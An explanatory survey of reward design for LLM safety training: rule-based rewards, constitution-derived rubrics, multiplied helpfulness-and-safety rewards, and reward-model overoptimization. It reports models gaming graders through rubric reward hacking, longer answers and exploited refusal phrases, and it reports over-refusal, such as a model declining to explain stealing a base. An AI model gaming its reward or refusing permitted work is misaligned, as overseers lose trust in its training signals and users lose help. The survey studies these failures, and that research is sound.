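Mu, Helyar and colleagues developed this method at OpenAI after problems with human ratings (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). In one experiment, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

The method starts from a policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a type of response. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who asks how to kill themselves should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods. The model should comply with everything else, including harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as one for a story in which a character dies by suicide.

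The researchers then wrote 21 yes-or-no statements about replies, which they call propositions. Examples are "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request" and "expresses an unambiguous statement of inability to comply". Each reply gets its reward in three steps:

1. A language model acting as grader reads the prompt, the reply and a proposition, and answers yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" is the proposition's score.
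2. The program combines these scores into probabilities for five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. For each class it multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the results so that the five sum to one.
3. It multiplies every proposition score and class probability by a weight and adds the total to the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model.

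In symbols,

R(x, y) = R_help(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

where φᵢ is one of the scores and wᵢ its weight. The same proposition can help or hurt depending on the request. A statement of inability is required in reply to a request for malware and is a fault in reply to a question about baseball.

### Fitting the weights

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the disallowed content. The rules determine the correct order, and training adjusts the weights to reproduce it. For each pair in which reply a should beat reply b, the loss is

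max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

This is zero once a leads by at least 1. Here is an invented example with three propositions, for a request for bomb-making instructions:

| Reply | Helpfulness reward | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Total, weights 1, −2, −2 | Total, weights 1, −2, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Refusal with an insult | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.27 | −0.28 |
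| Instructions | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.44 | −1.41 |

The helpfulness reward alone ranks the instructions first. The first set of weights puts the replies in the right order, but the insulting refusal scores only 0.17 higher than the instructions, so the loss for that pair is 0.83. Changing the weight on disallowed content from −2 to −3 widens the gap to 1.13 and reduces the loss to zero.

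Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labeled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

They also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal reply down to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied all of them by ten. Multiplying by ten has the same effect on the rules' part of the reward as dividing λ by ten. Hand-set weights generally caused more over-refusal than fitted ones. The model trained with the tenfold weights was about as safe as one trained on human safety ratings, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

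### Comparison with human feedback

The main experiment compared three versions of a large model. One learned only from helpfulness data, one also learned from human safety ratings, and one used the rules.

| Training | Safe replies, judged by people | Harmless requests answered, judged by people | Safe replies to harmful WildChat prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
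| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% | 95.5% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% | 99.5% |

Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 2, judged replies to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4 judged whether the models refused prompts from XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming words. The model trained on human ratings refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball, while the one trained on rules answered. Scores on four tests of general ability barely differed among the three models.

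Mu and colleagues describe training on rules as about as safe as training on human feedback, with far less over-refusal. The over-refusal claim is well supported, but the safety claim is generous, because on the harmful WildChat prompts the model trained on rules gave unsafe replies 4.8% of the time, four times the rate of the model trained on human ratings.

The summary measure, the F1 score, hides this difference. Here it is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which gives 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for human ratings and 95.8 for helpfulness only. The helpfulness-only model scores higher than the one trained on human safety ratings, although it had no safety training and gave unsafe replies to 14% of the WildChat prompts. Four in five of the prompts in the human evaluation were harmless, so even a model prone to unsafe replies had few chances to give one.

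The human ratings also had a flaw that rules avoid. The first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the rated sets for harmless prompts included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model had learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added bad refusals to the data and trained again, and the table shows the retrained model. A better mix of ratings might have narrowed the gap further, but such flaws usually show up only after training, and correcting a rule takes much less time than collecting new ratings.

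### Graders of different sizes

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the 518 labeled replies. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much computation.

| Proposition | Smallest | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Contains disallowed content | 7.4% | 92.5% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
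| States inability to comply | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 88.8% |
| Answers the request fully | 37.0% | 61.8% | 64.6% | 82.9% |

Average accuracy rises with the grader's size, but accuracy on individual propositions varies erratically. The medium grader was right only 29% of the time about whether a reply refused, far less often than the small one. A developer who switches to a cheaper grader therefore has to recheck its accuracy on every proposition. The largest grader's 93.6% accuracy may be an overestimate, since the researchers had tuned its instructions on the same replies.

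Models trained with smaller, less accurate graders stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for harmless requests, compared with 5% for requests that called for a hard refusal. With the largest grader, these rates were 1.5% and 0.3%.

### From Claude's constitution to 329 items

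OpenAI's 21 propositions cover a narrow policy, mostly how to refuse. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a whole description of good behavior, the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. It discusses honesty, helpfulness, harm and human oversight in ordinary prose. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into a rubric, a list of separately scored items, and other models graded sample replies to find items that needed rewording. The final rubric has 329 items, about 60% of them on being helpful or avoiding harm.

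The items had to meet four requirements:

- **Coverage.** The rubric includes behaviors that nobody plans to adjust, such as accuracy and clarity, because training might otherwise change them unnoticed.
- **Coherence.** Each item describes a single behavior. Arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones are separate items, since a reply can do both or neither.
- **Monotonicity.** A higher score always means more of the behavior. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so each fault has its own item.
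- **Judgeability.** A grader must be able to score the item from the information it has. The researchers dropped deliberate underperformance because one reply cannot reveal what the model could have done.

One item measures how far a clever argument moves the model toward breaking an absolute rule. A reply that stays firm scores 0, one that wavers ("just this once") scores 1, and one that breaks the rule or comes close scores 2.

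Grading every reply on 329 items would be expensive, and many of the behaviors never arose in the experiments. Gaebler and colleagues kept the 89 items that they planned to adjust or whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that is "yes" 10% of the time.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, reduce the work of scoring in a different way. For each pair of replies, they choose five of 100 safety rules, favoring those on which the replies differ most and, to a lesser extent, those relevant to the prompt. The scores on these five rules determine which reply is preferred, and an ordinary reward model is trained on these preferences. This makes good use of a few rules, but the final reward is again a single number that doesn't show how a reply scored on each rule.

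### Faults that one reply cannot reveal

A grader can score 86 of the 89 items by reading the reply alongside worked examples. The other three concern sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), its opposite, and unequal treatment of different groups. For example, a grader can't tell from the text alone whether praise for a poem is flattery or an honest opinion.

For these items, the grader removes the user's opinion or identity from the prompt and keeps everything relevant to the task. The model answers the new prompt, and the grader compares the two answers, ignoring differences in tone and length. Suppose a user says they dislike a mathematical solution and the model rates it 3 out of 5. If the model rates the same solution 5 when the user expresses no view, the rating has moved toward the user's opinion.

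This is a much better test of sycophancy than counting compliments, but it is noisy, because a model may rate the same poem differently on two tries. Averaging over many prompts removes most of that noise from an evaluation, but a reward has to score each reply individually.

### Weights from AI rankings

Three models took part: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each read the full constitution, picked the best of several replies to a prompt, then the best of the rest, and so on until it had ranked them all. The researchers chose weights that made these choices as likely as possible under the rule

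P(pick y next) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R)

where R is the weighted sum of item scores and the sum on the right covers the replies that remain. With two replies left, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model that ranked the replies also graded them and later received the training, so its own biases could enter at every stage.

One such bias appeared in the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings, which had a positive weight on sycophancy although the constitution that Gemma had just read discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing, but here the researchers could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. After training, all three models' ratings depended much less on whether the user claimed to like the text, even for a type of text absent from training. Some dependence remained,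 which the researchers attribute partly to grading errors.

A rubric can also keep a bias out of the reward if none of its items can represent that bias. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data on job recommendations to favor gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias, and so did the models trained with them. The rubric reward barely changed, because its discrimination item measures unequal treatment but not which gender benefits.

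### Changing one weight at a time

To change behavior, the researchers adjusted a few weights, picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt from a fixed pool, and trained the model to imitate those replies.

Raising the weight on four helpfulness items made all three models more helpful and more harmful. The test prompts made this almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected cases where the more helpful of two existing replies was less safe. The judge also counted full assistance with a harmful request as helpful. The experiment still shows that adjusting the weight gives fairly fine control over the balance between helpfulness and safety.

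Rewarding conservative arguments and penalizing liberal ones also moved all three models to the right, even on topics such as abortion and guns that they had not been trained on. Varying these weights let Gemma and Qwen match or exceed the full range of political lean found among other current models. The political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but a higher weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative versions more liberal, especially for Gemma.

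General abilities stayed broadly stable on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, although some trained models scored below their starting point. The researchers used only 200 questions from each test. With that many questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about six points, so a modest loss would be hard to detect.

### Exploiting a rubric

Gaebler and colleagues could reward only replies already in their pools. In reinforcement learning, a model keeps writing new replies and can find some that satisfy the grader without being good. Gaebler and colleagues call this an open question for their method, and other 2026 studies suggest it is a serious one.

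Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with a separate rubric for each question. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit, and a credit counted as false if all three rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of false credits on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

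The most common error, a third of the total, was giving credit for an item with two requirements when the reply met only one. This supports the rule that each item should describe a single behavior. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

Better grading solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to its starting point. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something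 out, so longer answers with more claims scored well even as the number of false claims grew.

For refusals, OpenAI's rules are less prone to this fault because 12 of the 15 propositions for a hard refusal describe something to avoid. For harmless requests, answer quality depends mainly on the helpfulness reward, which can have its own biases.

Adding up item scores creates another weakness. Suppose ten items count equally and one is "tells the user to call an ambulance". A reply that omits this advice but satisfies the other nine items still scores 0.9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested for this in medical training. Scores on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but scores on separate physician-written criteria for whether the reply makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost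 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A KL penalty restored the lost quality only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

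Their remedy is to group related items and give credit only if the reply satisfies the whole group. If the ambulance item shares a group with four others, omitting it now costs half the reward. Grouping the original items word for word recovered about a third of the lost quality. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's credit for specific failures such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. It also asks the grader for one verdict on several requirements, the type of judgment that Mahmoud and colleagues found graders most often get wrong. (OpenAI's later safe-completion training also moved away from adding, and multiplies helpfulness by safety.)

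Other researchers are trying to detect and prevent reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a grader to identify when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks how far the training grader overrates a model compared with a stronger grader. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the dropout method omits randomly chosen items at every step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. RubricArmor instead repairs faulty rubrics before training.

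Most of this evidence comes from medicine and science, where good answers are long and detailed. In safety training, *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a rubric for AI agents, which act through tools such as web search. Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score for using tools correctly fell from 83.7 to 79.5. All but one type of check was an ordinary program, such as a test for whether the agent called a forbidden tool, so there was less grader error to exploit. The researchers still penalized the model for leaving out its written reasoning, to keep it from skipping that step as a shortcut to safe-looking behavior.

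### Changes in qualities that nobody scored

A reward can also change qualities that nobody intended to change. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect by asking models to rewrite texts. Simple formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The side effect is the share of the total change that is not in the requested direction. If a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.3, and both reading difficulty and formality rise by 0.3, the share is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.71.

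Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.72, so its unrequested changes were about as large as the requested ones. When asked only to make a text harder to read, the model usually made the text more formal too. Training a smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalized unrequested changes in difficulty and formality, reduced the total error about as much as picking the best of 128 attempts, but side effects remained. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

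Correcting a known bias can create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized long replies during training. The replies became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, neither of which happened in training without the penalty. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of texts cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward is known. Evaluators have to examine what the retrained model writes and track other qualities too. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

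Gaebler and colleagues examined new text from their trained models and found that political lean and harmfulness were largely separate. But they tested only a few of the 89 scored behaviors, and the rubric's other 240 items had no weight in the reward.

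## Helpfulness multiplied by safety: OpenAI's safe-completion reward

When a reward adds separate scores for helpfulness and safety, a high helpfulness score can make up for a low safety score. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI multiplied the two scores instead, so a reply that scores zero on safety gets no reward. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to answer or refuse based on whether the request was acceptable, but it trained GPT-5 to consider whether the answer would be safe. OpenAI calls this safe-completion training.

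### From the request to the answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same information about fireworks, namely the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, fully answered the request that reads like an engineering exercise. It refused the other, which opens with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", in one sentence.

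A request is dual-use if it seems legitimate but a detailed answer could help someone do harm. Many questions about biology and computer security are dual-use, and a model that can only answer or refuse will handle some of them badly. GPT-5 withheld the fireworks figures, pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to match. Under the old policy, the model refused any prompt that sought instructions for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. Under the new test, "meaningful facilitation", an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Meaningful facilitation includes step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas. The model may give a broad overview of how thieves usually steal cars, but not highly actionable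 instructions.

The request still matters in one case. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

### How the reward works

Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. It can answer directly, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest something else. After a second model filters out unsafe answers, GPT-5 learns to reproduce the rest without seeing the policy. OpenAI had trained o3 similarly, but with only two options, to comply or to refuse.

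The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

r = h × s

Two graders read the prompt and the final answer. The safety grader gives a score s of 1 to an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 to a severe or definite violation, and something in between to a mild or borderline one. The helpfulness grader gives a score h between 0 and 1, which is high if the answer helps either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's well-being and underlying goals. For example, a refusal can help indirectly if it is clearly explained and offers relevant alternatives.

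A refusal can therefore earn a good score. In one training example from the first stage, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The answer is a refusal that explains that hiding goods is illegal and suggests saving up for the earbuds. The user may not find this helpful, but h rewards more than doing what the user asked.

### Product, sum and threshold

The table shows invented scores for four possible answers to a user's dangerous request, combined in different ways. The sum weights helpfulness at 0.6 and safety at 0.4.

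| Answer | h | s | Product | Sum | Threshold, ordinary prompt | Threshold, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Full answer, borderline safety | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.60 |

The threshold columns follow a rule that Meta used for its Llama 2 models in 2023. The researchers tagged prompts that might draw unsafe answers. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

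The sum ranks the unsafe answer above the bare refusal. Reducing the weight on helpfulness below about 0.53 would correct this, but a different set of answers might need a different weight. The size of the gaps between rewards also matters. If a base model writes the first three answers equally often, the standard objective with λ = 0.1 gives the unsafe answer a probability of 25% under the sum and less than 1% under the product.

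On an ordinary prompt, Meta's rule gives the first three answers the same rewards as the product does. On a tagged prompt, it ignores helpfulness, so the model has no incentive to write a useful refusal instead of a bare one.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety lets a model trade some safety for helpfulness, even though Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. With s = 0.6, the borderline answer gets a higher reward than the entirely safe refusal with alternatives, but with s = 0.4 it would get a lower one. The grader's choice between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore determines which answer the model learns to write. Safe RLHF, by contrast, sets a numerical limit on harm, though it applies that limit only to the average.

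### When the safety grader is wrong

If the safety grader misses the danger in the full unsafe answer and gives it s = 1, the reward rises from 0 to 1, the maximum. Under the sum, the same mistake raises the reward from 0.60 to 1. The product therefore penalizes detected harm more than the sum does, but its reward also changes more when the grader misses harm.

Suppose the grader misses the danger in a fraction e of such unsafe answers and gives the rest a zero. An unsafe answer earns e on average, which is more than a bare refusal earns once e exceeds 10%, but more than a refusal with useful alternatives earns only once e exceeds 50%. Giving credit for good refusals therefore leaves more room for grading errors and also makes the model more pleasant to use. But this margin may not last, because training favors wording that gets past the grader, and e could be close to 1 for that wording.

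The opposite mistake encourages over-refusal. If the grader wrongly gives zero to a fraction f of good answers to a harmless question, answering scores 1 − f on average. Once f exceeds 50%, a refusal that scores 0.5 gets more reward than answering.

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced the model that judged safety on open-ended prompts with an extremely bad grader, a rule that gave full marks to any answer containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry". A model trained in the usual way soon earned nearly the maximum reward but did poorly with a rigorous judge. To fix this, they included versions of each task that a program can check reliably, such as multiple-choice questions, and penalized gaps between the rewards on the two kinds of prompt. A model trained this way still learned to satisfy the faulty rule,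 but the rigorous judge rated it much safer than the first.

### What the matched models show

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on two pairs of models. For the matched pair, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

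Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Two-thirds of the prompts were about illicit behavior. A reasoning model judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about crime. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness. The scale partly explains this gain, because it gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety advice 2 and one with useful alternatives 3. Training had also rewarded the model for adding such advice and alternatives to its refusals.

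Human ratings provide a better check. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which.

| Human judgment | Matched pair, refusal training | Matched pair, safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

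The rest of the helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also usually preferred the safe-completion model when they weighed helpfulness and safety together. In the matched pair, they gave the safe-completion model the lowest safety rating a third less often than the other model. They gave GPT-5 Thinking that rating half as often as o3.

The matched pair is good evidence that the new training made answers more helpful without making them less safe. It can't show that multiplying helpfulness by safety caused the improvement, because the new training changed the reward, the example answers and perhaps the policy. Yuan and colleagues did not report a version trained with a sum or a threshold, so the arithmetic above is still the main argument for multiplying.

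The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, provides weaker evidence because the models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The automatic grader rated GPT-5 Thinking 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, but nobody can tell how much of this came from safe-completions. Still, OpenAI could use the method in a leading product and improve on its predecessor. Excluding ties, the safe-completion model won about 64% of the helpfulness comparisons in both pairs, so GPT-5's other advantages did not visibly widen the lead.

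The automatic grader and the reviewers also used different standards of safety. The grader applied OpenAI's policy, which also guided the training, so its results are partly circular, as with Perspective API. The reviewers never saw the policy and judged for themselves whether an answer might enable harm, so some may have called a general overview of car theft unsafe even though the policy allows it. The two sets of safety figures are therefore not comparable, but both found the new training at least as safe, and together they are more convincing than either result alone.

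### How bad the remaining failures were

Yuan and colleagues also had a reasoning model grade the severity of each unsafe answer, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. They didn't give this grader OpenAI's policy. Severity is negligible if even the worst outcome would be minor or if harm is extremely unlikely. It is high if the worst outcome would be grave or if at least moderate harm is very likely.

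In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less severe. This fits the reward's design, which scores a mild violation higher than a serious one. The design may also explain why the matched model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about crime. A model that tries to be useful will sometimes say too much when a refusal would have been safe. Yuan and colleagues suggest that these extra failures were probably mild.

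They also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some that only sounded dangerous. In the matched pair, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. In the production pair, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Those percentages are shares of the unsafe answers, not of all answers, so a model could lower its share of serious failures just by adding mild ones. GPT-5 Thinking instead gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its rate of serious failures fell by more than the two-thirds that the percentages suggest. But the figures come only from the production pair, so they can't establish how much of the reduction is due to the reward.

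### Other scales chosen by hand

In a 2026 design for open-ended prompts, Wang and colleagues give −1.0 to an unsafe answer, 1.25 to a safe one and 2.50 to one that is both safe and friendly, such as a refusal that suggests a legal alternative. Friendliness can't make up for an unsafe answer here, just as helpfulness can't when OpenAI multiplies it by safety.

Their judge checks each answer for ten types of harm and compares the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". An answer counts as safe if the log-odds of "safe" exceed 1.0 (a probability of 73%) for most types and don't fall below −0.5 (38%) for any. An answer could therefore pass even if "unsafe" was the more probable word for four of the ten types.

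The sizes of the three rewards affect the main training update only when all three levels occur in one group of answers to the same prompt. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. A safe answer grouped with two unsafe ones therefore scores about 1.41, and so does a friendly answer grouped with two plain safe ones.

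Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, also use a product, but they leave the language model's weights unchanged. A separate program, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how to revise the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The model then tries again until its answer scores well enough or it runs out of attempts. The reward is

r = q⁶ × s⁴

where q measures the quality of the answer (mainly coherence and relevance) and s its safety. If any critical safety score falls below a cut-off, for which they suggest 0.8, the reward is zero.

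The exponents greatly reduce the reward for middling scores. An answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.6 would earn 0.54 from a plain product but only about 0.07 here, even before the cut-off. Safety takes priority mainly because of the cut-off. Quality has the larger exponent, so a 10% drop in quality reduces the reward by 47%, while a 10% drop in safety reduces it by 34%.

Orme and colleagues chose the exponents after trying various combinations on one model, where the best scored 0.833 and another scored 0.822. They seem to have scored each combination with its own version of the reward. If so, even a larger difference would not prove that the answers were better. Across four small models, the full system raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.818. However, always adding the raw record of earlier attempts to the instructions reached 0.807, so learning when to use each strategy added little. The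 adaptive system needed fewer attempts, about 3.7 on average versus roughly 4.5 to 5.2 for most fixed strategies. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so these results also lack an independent check.

### Safe-completions in OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI releases each major model with a system card, a report on the model's training and safety tests. According to the GPT-5 card, all the models in that family used safe-completions. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2, describes the safety approach as largely the same.

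OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives results for biology prompts that show the balance between the two kinds of error shifting from one version to the next:

| Result on biology prompts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, severe-risk prompts | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers, dual-use prompts | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless prompts not refused | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

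Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals fell from 30.4% to 1.1%, while unsafe answers to dual-use prompts rose from 4.5% to 8.9%. These models probably used safe-completion training, and if so, the method has not ended the conflict between safety and avoiding needless refusals. The tradeoff may still be reasonable, especially since OpenAI runs separate classifiers that can block dangerous answers.

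OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section called "Safe Completions" and uses the "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure. This is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the policy. It does not include helpfulness, so a bare refusal would pass. OpenAI tests for over-refusal separately and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 in both respects. OpenAI also applies the idea to agents, checking what the model did as well as what it wrote, because a polite final message can follow a harmful action. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), published for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps the sections on safe completions for chat and for agents. OpenAI's continued use of the name does not establish that it still multiplies h by s.

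OpenAI has also brought back some judgment of who is asking by training Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users its systems flag as potentially high risk. This gives the model some of the context that a single prompt may lack, but it adds another classifier whose mistakes can lead to needless refusals.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside test of a later model, found a serious gap in the model's own safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. Earlier models tested the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved like this. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the benchmark. The versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout.

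## What happens when a reward is pushed too far: the gold-reward experiments

Every reward described so far contains errors, and stronger steering favors the texts that benefit from those errors. To find out how far a reward can be pushed, researchers would have to measure the true objective repeatedly as the steering increases, which would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters.

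### A reward model in place of people

The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true objective. This model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labeled as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then steered a language model toward a high proxy score and tracked the gold score, which they did not use for steering.

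The experiments steered text generation with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 responses, the one that scored highest on the same proxy was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

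### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the steered model and the base model. Gao and colleagues set the base model's average gold score to zero and found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the early gain per unit of d, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, and the second can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

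The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak. The score returns to the base model's level at d = α/β, at twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank everything the base model might write by reward, and let u be the share of its output that scores lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of n draws, a response at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u], and E[ln u] is −1/n for the winning response. Therefore

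KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16, the KL divergence is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84, so d, its square root, is about 1.35. The next table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, 16 draws give 90% of the possible gain, and the gold reward would fall back to the base model's level at about 24 million draws. Drawing too many samples lowers the reward slowly because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

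Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

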